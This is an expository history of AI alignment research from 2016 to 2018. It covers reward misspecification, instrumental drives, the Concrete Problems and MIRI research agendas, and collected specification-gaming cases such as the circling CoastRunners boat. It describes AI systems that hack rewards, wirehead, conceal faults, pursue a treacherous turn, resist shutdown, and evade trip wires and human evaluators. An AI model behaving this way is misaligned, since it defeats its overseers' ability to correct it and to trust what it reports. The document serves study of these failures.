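# Misspecified and gamed objectives as the main account of AI misalignment, 2016 to 2018

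## The wrong-goal picture that researchers inherited in 2016

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users actually want. Between 2016 and 2018, most technical writing on the problem attributed the danger to the objective. On this view, people write down a goal that differs from the one they have in mind, and a capable machine pursues the written one. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities turned this idea into experiments and formal models in those years, but they inherited it from philosophy and earlier computer science, and before that from old stories about wishes. Few people at the time examined the accompanying assumption that a system's goal is the one somebody gave it.

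### Rewards and what they stand for

Much of the period's work concerned reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which decisions earn the most reward. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* explains the method with a digital mouse in a maze of food and traps. The maze's state at each moment includes the mouse's position and the remaining food. The mouse picks an action from a fixed list, such as turning, moving or gnawing. The state then changes, and the mouse receives a reward, a number that is positive for food and negative for a trap. A policy is a rule that determines which action the mouse takes in each state. Training runs the mouse through many mazes and shifts its policy toward the actions that brought more reward.

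The mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, however the agent got there. If the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

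r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. The designer's wishes enter this sum only through the rewards.

Suppose the designer wants the mouse to find its way out of the maze. Reaching the exit gives 3 points and ends the run. To encourage the mouse, the designer also puts a piece of cheese worth 1 point at a junction 20 steps from the start and 20 from the exit, and the cheese reappears every four steps. A run lasts at most 100 steps, and late points count as much as early ones (γ = 1). A mouse that eats one piece and walks out gets 4 points, while one that stays at the junction gets about 20. Leaving late is also worse than staying, because the mouse would miss five pieces of cheese on the walk to the exit and gain only 3 points, so the best policy for the written reward never leaves the maze.

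In this example, the points are the proxy reward, the measurable objective that the agent receives. Getting out is the intended objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Any difference between the two is reward misspecification. Teachers of the subject knew the problem well. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), includes a chess version. The program should receive +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nothing for capturing pieces, because it may then learn to capture pieces even if that loses the game.

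### Midas, the chess robot and the smile

King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does, including his food and his family. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied a similar fable to computers, that of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until he nearly drowns. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that if the rules for victory in a war game differ from what a country really wishes, a machine playing it may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

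Midas and the apprentice make wishes that are plainly dangerous when carried out literally. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals would be dangerous too. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system is built. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it will rate a shutdown as a very bad outcome and try to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. It has a reason to rewrite itself, since a better algorithm would improve all its future play, and a reason to protect its goal, since a different goal could lead it to act against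 its present one. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and they require no malice or emotion. In unusual cases, an agent might gain by changing its goals. During a conflict, for example, it could add a desire for retribution and show this to its rivals to make its threat credible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, relied heavily on both. MIRI's *Three Misconceptions in Edge.org's Conversation on "The Myth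 of AI"* (2014) gives the example of a machine that calculates digits of pi, for which the best course is to turn all available resources into computers and remove the people who might interfere. The wrong-goal picture seemed so grave because a strong system with a mistaken objective would have a reason to stop people from fixing it, while a weak one would just do a bad job until somebody fixed it.

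The chess robot could also go wrong if its objective is a large number in the register that counts its wins, because the easiest way to achieve that is to raise the number without playing chess. This is wireheading, which means obtaining high reward by tampering with the reward signal or the sensors that feed it. The name comes from rats with wires in their pleasure centers that kept pressing a button and refused food. Omohundro thought a designer could avoid wireheading by stating the objective in terms of what should happen in the world. That is reasonable advice for someone who writes a planner's objective by hand, but it is harder to follow with a reinforcement learner, because its reward always reaches it as a signal.

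Bostrom calls the Midas problem perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". In the best-known example, which John Danaher recounts in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the goal is "make us smile". The AI could paralyze people's faces into permanent smiles, which is more efficient than amusing them. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers.

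Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the clearest explanation of why each patch should fail in November 2014, in a comment on an Edge.org debate about "the myth of AI". When a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. This can happen when variables compete. Suppose a plot of land is divided between factories, with share w, and forest, with share f, so that w + f = 1. If people value both, say as log w + log f, the best division is half and half. An objective that contains only log w has its maximum at w = 1, because any land taken from the forest adds to the factories' share. As the forest shrinks to nothing, log f falls without limit, so no division is worse by the measure that includes both.

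*Edge instantiation*, an essay that builds on Russell's observation, applies it to smiles, where the solution with the most smiles makes each one as small as possible. Ambiguity in the word "smile" would explain why a machine sometimes picks a strange case, but not why the highest-scoring solutions so regularly sit at the edge, a pattern that writers in 2017 and 2018 discussed under the name of Goodhart's law. Russell said only that this happens "often". According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, Russell's conclusion is likely to hold when the system drives its chosen variables to values they would not reach naturally, and is less obvious when plausible values are enough. For example, a quota of 40 percent for factories leaves room for forest, even if nothing in the objective protects it.

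The meaning of "intention" also needs clarifying. Wolf-Brenner points out that people use AI precisely because it finds solutions they had not thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that it estimated a human player would choose one time in 10,000. Its programmers had not planned the move, but it hardly violated their intentions, since they wanted wins within the rules and the move served that goal. Separating the unanticipated from the unwanted, a distinction Wolf-Brenner proposes for further work, resolves the problem. The intended objective depends on what people would accept as success, so a surprising method counts against a system only if it harms something they care about.

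Bostrom also gave a reason to distrust an AI's good behavior. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes at length a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it gets smarter, but acts directly on its real criteria once it is strong enough. The AI may have planned this from the start, but Bostrom also describes a case without initial deceit. An AI has the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy", and for a long time it can pursue this only by decent means, such as answering questions helpfully, being charming and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it could not yet get away with that, it might hide the idea until it could. The AI's goal stays the same while its options change, so good behavior in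 testing is weak evidence that the engineers wrote the right goal. Bostrom had no real example of such a system in 2014, and the argument shows that a treacherous turn is possible without establishing how likely it is.

### The objective as the goal

In each of these stories, somebody gives the machine a goal and the machine then has that goal. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) sets up the control problem the same way. A programmer has a human value in mind, such as happiness, and all the difficulty is in finding a utility function (a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is) that captures that value.

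This was literally true of a planning program. A planner contains a model that gives the probability P(s | a) that plan a will lead to outcome s, and a function U that scores outcomes. For each plan, it adds up P(s | a) · U(s) over the possible outcomes, then carries out the plan with the highest total. The objective is a part of the program that the machine uses in every decision, so a programmer who edits it changes what the machine pursues. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traced the design back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work in 1963.

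Reinforcement learning had its own reason to equate reward with goals, known as the reward hypothesis. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, quote Richard Sutton's 2004 version: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. If that is what a goal is, whoever chooses the reward chooses the goal. This inference looked safe in theory because an optimal policy maximizes the reward by definition. In actual training, however, the reward strengthens some behavior and weakens other behavior, and the finished policy need not contain any copy of the reward.

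Omohundro partly anticipated this in the 2008 talk, allowing that designers might at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro argued that the goals would later become explicit, because a system that rewrites itself needs an explicit goal to guide the changes, and because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles. On this view, a sufficiently advanced system ends up with an explicit utility function whatever it started from. The argument doesn't settle which utility function that would be, or whether the designers would recognize it.

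By 2018 the older picture was well established in the field. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) list "value specification", getting an AI to work toward the right goals, among the problems that appear in several research agendas. They include reward gaming and side effects (harm to things the objective leaves out) under this heading. They also report a dissenting view from Eric Drexler, who told them that a highly capable AI need not be an agent with a goal, since increasingly automated research with AI tools could reach the same level of capability.

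The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" date from 2019. Outer alignment is the match between a training objective and what people want, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and the goal a trained system pursues. Nobody in 2016 sorted problems by these terms, so they are only retrospective labels when applied to earlier work.

### Would it not know what we meant?

Many readers of these stories objected that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely see that nobody wanted this outcome. Bill Hibbard raised the objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces and ends up covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet cannot tell a tiny smiley from a human face. The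 psychologist Steven Pinker made the same objection in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* in 2018, writing that the stories refute themselves because the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence.

Defenders of the stories granted that the AI would understand what its programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, answers that the AI knows this but pursues smiles, and the programmers' intention in choosing that goal is not part of the goal. Yudkowsky had similarly told Hibbard's side that there is no sensible ghost inside the machine that reads the code and corrects the programmer's mistakes, though people imagine one. The answer is especially strong against Pinker, because he says in the same article that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If he is right,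 an AI could be smart enough to recognize an intention without wanting to honor it.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of their morality. He questioned why it would then be technically difficult to get the machine to follow that morality. He proposed choosing a number of admirable people, all of them dead so that the AI couldn't tamper with their preferences, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis thereby conceded that understanding morality doesn't by itself motivate a machine to follow it, and tried to use that understanding to supply the motive.

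Rob Bensinger's reply, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, begins with the familiar point that one can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. What Bensinger adds about timing is more useful. If the programmers install Davis's rule before the AI understands much, they must define "preference" and "disapprove" themselves, in code, and they may get it wrong. If they wait until it understands, they are asking for help from a system that already has some other goal, and they need grounds to trust its answer. Whether there is a workable moment in between is the real disagreement, and neither side had an experiment to settle it. (When language models later turned out to know a good deal about human values, people argued over what MIRI had predicted, and Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that the essay had ever claimed machines would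 fail to understand them.)

Loosemore objected to the kind of machine these stories imagine. He argued that an intelligent system would know that its own reasoning can fail, so it could hardly answer "I don't care" when its programmers protest that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip comes from a design error. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a goal that the programmers regret is not a false belief that their protest could correct. The system may agree with everything they say about how the mistake came about and still pursue the goal. Loosemore's point about design is harder to dismiss. The stories assume a planner that has explicit goals and calculates expected utility, and nobody had built one that worked at anything like a human level. In the roughly seven billion human minds that did exist, a great many weak constraints settle together, and the goal isn't written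 down in any one place. The neural networks that researchers were training in 2016 resembled these minds more than they resembled the planner. Loosemore took that as grounds for confidence, but it also means that the designers of such a system can't look up what it is pursuing in its code.

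## Two research agendas of summer 2016

In the summer of 2016, two groups turned the wrong-goal stories into lists of research problems for machine learning. In June, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) for people who train and deploy present-day systems. In July, MIRI announced *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), an agenda by four of its researchers for far more capable systems. The lists overlap a good deal, but faults in the objective dominate only MIRI's, and a remedy that counts as progress on one list can count as a failure on the other.

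### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues studied accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Because the definition depends on the designer's intention, it excludes deliberate misuse and any harm that the designer foresees and accepts. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected to this boundary. One of their cases is the Netflix Prize, which improved the company's recommendations but led to a class action over the exposure of customers' private records. Companies may knowingly choose such a tradeoff, in which case the harm is not an accident under the 2016 definition. The 2016 paper does list privacy, fairness and abuse as separate topics that deserve work, so the objection is weaker against its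 definition than against treating accidents as the whole of safety.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, and illustrates each kind with a fictional office-cleaning robot. In some cases the designer has written the wrong objective, and maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The robot may cause a side effect, such as knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It may also engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that fits the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for an environment free of messes could disable its vision or cover the messes with something it can't see through.

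In other cases the designer knows the right objective, or at least how to check it, but it isn't practical to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but people wouldn't want a robot that did that. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behavior from a small number of checks.

Finally, the objective may be correct, but the system may learn from too little data or from the wrong data. One such problem is safe exploration. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies, for example, should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Another is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office or wash the office pets with soap.

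Machine learning researchers had already written extensively about two of the five problems, exploration and distributional shift. They had written much less about wrong objectives, and Amodei and colleagues described their own proposals there as preliminary. Amodei and colleagues attributed the gap to the simplicity of earlier systems, because side effects are more likely in a complex environment and an agent may need some sophistication to hack its reward dangerously.

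### Six sources of reward hacking

A designer who wants a robot to keep an office clean can't reward cleanliness directly, because the robot sees the office only through a camera. So the designer rewards the absence of messes in the camera image, which matches cleanliness as long as the camera works and points at the room. Partially observed goals like this one are the first of six sources of reward hacking in the paper. In theory, some reward function of the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often depends on long and complicated histories, which makes it too hard to use.

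An agent that is more complex and has more strategies available is more likely to find one that exploits an error in the code that computes its reward, just as longer programs have more bugs. Rewards based on abstract concepts such as tidiness have another weakness. A neural network may have to learn the concept, and people can construct inputs that such networks misjudge badly. An optimizer can exploit the learned reward if it is far too high in even one direction.

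Under Goodhart's law, which Amodei and colleagues quote from economics, a metric ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. A cleaning robot's success may ordinarily rise with the amount of bleach it uses, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it can earn that reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Feedback loops are a special case in which the objective amplifies itself. Suppose an advertising system measures an ad's usefulness by clicks and shows popular ads in larger type. A briefly popular ad then gets larger type, which brings more clicks and still larger type, until clicks are a poor measure of the ad's usefulness.

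The last source is environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, which makes wireheading possible. The authors thought wireheading was especially hard to prevent. If the reward comes from a person, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes these errors to general causes, not just to careless designers who could each have chosen a better objective. Nobody can give a robot a perfect view of an office, for example, so a method that narrows the gap between the office and the camera image would help every designer of such a robot. The argument about causes is convincing, but the paper has little evidence about how much damage they do. It concedes that engineers can often catch a faulty reward in testing, as with ad systems, where the company loses some revenue temporarily. Its forecast that reward hacking will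 become more common as agents become more complex rests on scattered cases, including agents that used glitches to win video games. The best-known example, a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race, came later that year.

### Penalties that backfire

Nobody can list every harmful side effect in advance, so the obvious remedy is a general penalty for changing the world. In the simplest version, the agent loses reward in proportion to d(sₜ, s₀), the distance between the present state and the starting state. But this distance includes changes the agent didn't cause. If an employee hangs a coat on a chair, the distance grows, and the agent gains reward by removing the coat. The agent would therefore resist other people's actions and even natural changes.

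A better version compares the state that results from the agent's actions with the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The coat then appears in both states, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box isn't really passive. Relative reachability, a later measure, also needed such a baseline. The result also depends on how the designer represents states, since a spinning fan can be represented as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

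Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. A measure of influence already existed under the name of empowerment. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the later state S, which is roughly how much the state can reveal about what the agent did. Mutual information can't exceed the information in the actions themselves, so for an agent with n possible actions

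I(A; S) ≤ log₂ n.

An agent that can either press a button or leave it alone has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million houses. An agent that can put a pen in any of eight drawers has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A penalty on empowerment would therefore restrict the pen more than the power cut, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how serious the consequences are. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does raises its empowerment to the maximum. The penalty can also encourage damage, because a robot can lower its empowerment by breaking a vase now, which removes the option of breaking it later.

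Other ideas in the paper avoid these problems but are vaguer. An agent might learn a side-effect penalty from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture. It might be uncertain about its reward and assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, but this again needs a baseline. Or it might model the interests of the people around it. This last approach is closest to what designers want, because a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. The authors thought practical systems of this kind were a long way off.

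The proposals against reward hacking also have admitted weaknesses. Capping the total reward stops an agent from favoring improbable schemes with huge payoffs, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. Combining several rewards makes hacking harder unless one trick works on all of them. Training a reward function in advance and then freezing it prevents the agent from influencing it, but the designers can't improve it either. A second agent could search for situations that the first rates highly and people rate badly, but it would have to be more powerful than the first.

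Model lookahead applies to agents that plan by predicting future states, and it bases reward on the plan, before the agent carries it out. Once an agent has replaced its reward function, the old function can no longer influence it, but while the agent is still planning the replacement, the old function can give that plan a low score. As a backup, the paper suggests trip wires, which are deliberate vulnerabilities that engineers monitor so they can detect an agent that exploits one and shut it down. A sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and cheat somewhere less obvious.

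### Learning from rare evaluations

For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed a research problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (runs of the task), but its performance counts in all of them. Suppose it cleans 1,000 offices and a person inspects 100. The simplest method learns only from the 100 inspected offices, so it learns slowly. The aim is to use the other 900 as well and learn almost as fast as if someone had inspected them all. The episodes in which the agent sees its reward can be chosen at random, or the agent can request the evaluations that would teach it most, a version Amodei and colleagues found more interesting.

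To do this well, the agent has to find easily obtained signals that predict the one that is hard to obtain, and learn when to trust them. It might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" approximates a detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt is almost as good and even easier. An agent rewarded for the user's reaction benefits from sweeping dirt under the rug, but an agent that uses the reaction only to predict a later inspection gains nothing by it and makes its own evidence less reliable. The argument explicitly assumes that the rare evaluation is reliable, since an inspector who never looked under the rug would still reward the agent for hiding dirt there.

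"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with rewards given on a random 10 percent of episodes. The next step was Atari games, where the agent would rely on the displayed score and could sometimes alter the display without altering the real score. The paper also proposed a hierarchy of agents, in which the top agent sets goals for those below and rewards them for meeting those goals. The top agent then needs feedback only rarely. A footnote observes that the lower agents may fail to serve the top agent's real goals, just as the top agent may fail to serve people's.

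Failures in learning call for other methods. An engineer can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only when there are few dangers and the engineer knows them all. Simulators and trusted backup policies extend the idea. The central difficulty with distributional shift is unwarranted confidence. Speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and often give their errors high confidence. Statistical methods can correct for a change in the mix of inputs if the right answer for each input stays the same, but nobody can test that assumption without labeled data from the new conditions, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

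Oversight and exploration can fail together for reasons that have little to do with algorithms. Raji and Dobbe cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify her as she crossed the road, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber could review its drivers' behavior afterward, but managers rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". She might have lived if the software had used a better exploration algorithm, or if a supervisor had watched the recordings.

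### MIRI's eight problems

Taylor and colleagues began with what capable systems would do. They argued that the better a learner is at finding solutions its programmers didn't think of, the better it is at finding loopholes, so improving a game-playing agent can make it worse at the game its programmers care about. A learner that has learned that its programmers would correct a faulty objective also has an incentive to conceal the fault. They therefore rejected, as a long-term solution, any method that depends on a system not learning something it could discover. This would exclude the trip wires proposed in *Concrete Problems* and its proposal to stop an agent from learning how its reward is generated. They wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

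The eight problems in MIRI's agenda fall under two aims. Value specification means writing objectives that capture what people want, and error tolerance means building systems that do little harm when the objective is somewhat wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, instead groups the problems by whether a solution would reduce the system's autonomy.

Three of the research topics are inductive ambiguity identification, robust human imitation and informed oversight. The first is the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data don't settle a question, and to consult a person. In a well-known parable, an army's network learns to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, until researchers find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and the network was sorting by brightness. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, described a similar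 case from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. One approach, known as KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. Shown an American tank in sunshine, a KWIK system would find that the hypotheses based on tank type and brightness gave different answers, and would ask a person. Efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantees required the correct hypothesis to be in the set. Robust human imitation would replace the hand-written objective with the goal of doing what a trusted human would have done, though imitating an engineer may be harder than engineering. Informed oversight is the problem of supervising an agent that knows more about its own actions than its overseer does.

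The other five problems concern systems that act on their own. Generalizable environmental goals are goals about the world and not about sensor readings, and Taylor and colleagues work through an example with a sandwich. Someone puts a real sandwich in a room, and the state of the world at that moment becomes the goal state G. The system summarizes each state s as a short list of numbers, φ(s), and its utility is

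U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖,

so a state scores higher the more its summary resembles that of G. A photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, with a rock of the right weight on the scale, produces the same readings for now, but moving the camera would expose it. If φ has to predict future observations as well, it will plausibly separate the photograph from the sandwich. The system might still connect its sensors to a simulation that shows a sandwich whatever it does next, and then no future observation gives the fraud away. The authors' tentative answer is to require that φ change slowly. Just before the simulation takes over, the system could still look and find no sandwich, so its summary is far from φ(G), and it can't jump there in one step. They had not formalized this.

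A system that learned the concept "screwdriver" from examples might make extremely tiny ones because they are cheap to make. Conservative concepts would prevent this. Impact measures correspond to the side-effect penalties of *Concrete Problems*. The MIRI researchers add that a robot told to build a house with minimal impact might keep the owner out, because living in a house changes a person's life. They suggest treating effects that follow from the finished house as probably intended, and other effects as probably unintended.

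Mild optimization is the problem of designing systems that don't try too hard. Telling a system to accept any plan with a 99.9 percent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips isn't enough, because "make as many as physically possible" meets that standard and may be the first plan it considers. Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of actions. It is hard to define a pool of actions in which a random choice is safe and the top 1 percent are still good enough to complete the task. The last problem is to remove the incentives that Omohundro had described, such as the incentive to resist shutdown. Rewarding a system for shutting down on request gives it a reason to make people request it. A system that is uncertain about its goal has reason to defer to people, but only until it becomes confident, and it may become confident of the wrong goal.

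### The two lists side by side

The three-way sorting of *Concrete Problems* can be applied to MIRI's list as well.

| Where the fault lies | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Side effects; reward hacking | Human imitation; environmental goals; conservative concepts; impact measures; mild optimization; averting instrumental incentives |
| Oversight | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |
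| Learning | Safe exploration; distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |

Some of these placements are debatable. Conservative concepts deal with an objective the system learned itself, and ambiguity identification includes cases where the data don't determine the right reward, which *Concrete Problems* would assign to oversight. But six of MIRI's eight problems start from an objective that is wrong or hard to write down, compared with two of the five in *Concrete Problems*. Safe exploration has no counterpart on MIRI's list, and mild optimization has none in *Concrete Problems*.

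Amodei and colleagues define the learning row narrowly, as the case where the formal objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. This covers the robot that doesn't know what an outlet is, but not a system that understands its surroundings and, after training on a correct objective, pursues something else. Taylor and colleagues come closer to describing such a system. In the tank parable, every label is correct and the network still learns the wrong distinction. In discussing imitation, they doubt that anyone could be confident that a system was learning "our true goals" rather than similar ones that diverge in some undiscovered case. They treat this as a shortage of information, to be solved by asking people more questions.

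### Setting superintelligence aside

*Concrete Problems* deliberately avoids Bostrom's scenarios. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision, a complaint for which it cites Davis among others. In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei gave a further reason. He thought Bostrom was describing the same problems in a system more powerful than people, so his disagreement with those who studied such systems was "more tactical". With present-day systems, a researcher can suspect a fault, test for it, find that only part of it is there and try again. MIRI also thought it plausible that future general AI would resemble present-day machine learning. No experiment in 2016 could show whether a remedy that passed tests on weak systems would keep working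 on strong ones.

The press liked the modesty of Google's agenda. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put their bunker plans away, and MIT Technology Review said Google was trying to "carve out a middle way" between alarm and dismissal. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), had encouraged this reading by calling the five problems "minor issues today", though important for future systems.

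People who worried about advanced AI were just as pleased. Krakovna (2016), who had commented on the draft, called the paper a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, and MIRI's newsletter found it very promising. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post for the funder Open Philanthropy also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it highly and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors. According to Amodei, Oren Etzioni, a prominent skeptic of long-term AI risk, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Because Krakovna and Karnofsky had ties to the paper, Etzioni's praise is better evidence that it reached people who had not already been persuaded. Two years later, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed both agendas among the work it built on.

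## Collected examples of gamed objectives, 2016 to 2018

*Concrete Problems* (June 2016) could cite only scattered cases of reward hacking. Over the next two years, researchers collected many more from several branches of machine learning. These cases are called specification gaming, a general term that covers reward hacking by reinforcement learning agents and the same behavior in any other optimizing system.

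### The boat in the lagoon

Most people would say that the goal of CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the company's researchers included the game in an internal racing benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal. The assumption is reasonable for human players, who want to win the race anyway and hit the targets on their way.

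The boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its benchmark score was still higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, so someone had to watch it play to see that it wasn't racing.

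Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, class the boat as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If late rewards count as much as early ones (γ = 1), a loop through three states earns

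[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0.

If Φ measured the distance covered along the course, a circling boat would lose on one half of each loop the reward it gained on the other, whereas a reappearing target gives it reward on every loop. But a designer can use this remedy only after working out which number measures progress, and CoastRunners came with its own score.

OpenAI suggested remedies besides designing rewards carefully. An agent could learn from demonstrations, and since nearly all people try to finish the race, an agent that imitated them would too. People could also evaluate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which would favor finishing because racing games usually do.

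OpenAI acknowledged that these methods might also have flaws, and described two in the last one. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher. A neural network that infers the reward may also rate some strange situations far too highly, as *Concrete Problems* had warned. OpenAI did not try any of these methods on the boat. When researchers tested human feedback on other tasks the next year, a simulated robot hand learned to fool the people evaluating it.

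### Anecdotes from digital evolution

Researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms had been telling each other such stories for decades. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs or programs, scores each with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which came from the work of more than 50 researchers. Contributors of the chosen stories became coauthors, so the accounts are first-hand. About half of the collection describes legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble living things, which have little to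 do with gaming. The rest describes fitness functions that rewarded the wrong behavior, and bugs in software or hardware.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. When a pole of height h topples about its base, its middle moves h/2 sideways, which averages h/20 per second over ten seconds, so taller poles score higher. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

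A later researcher, Krcah, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. The first fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's center of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This time a creature evolved with a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Measured jumping performance improved nearly tenfold, and, as with the boat, the trick became clear only when people watched the creature.

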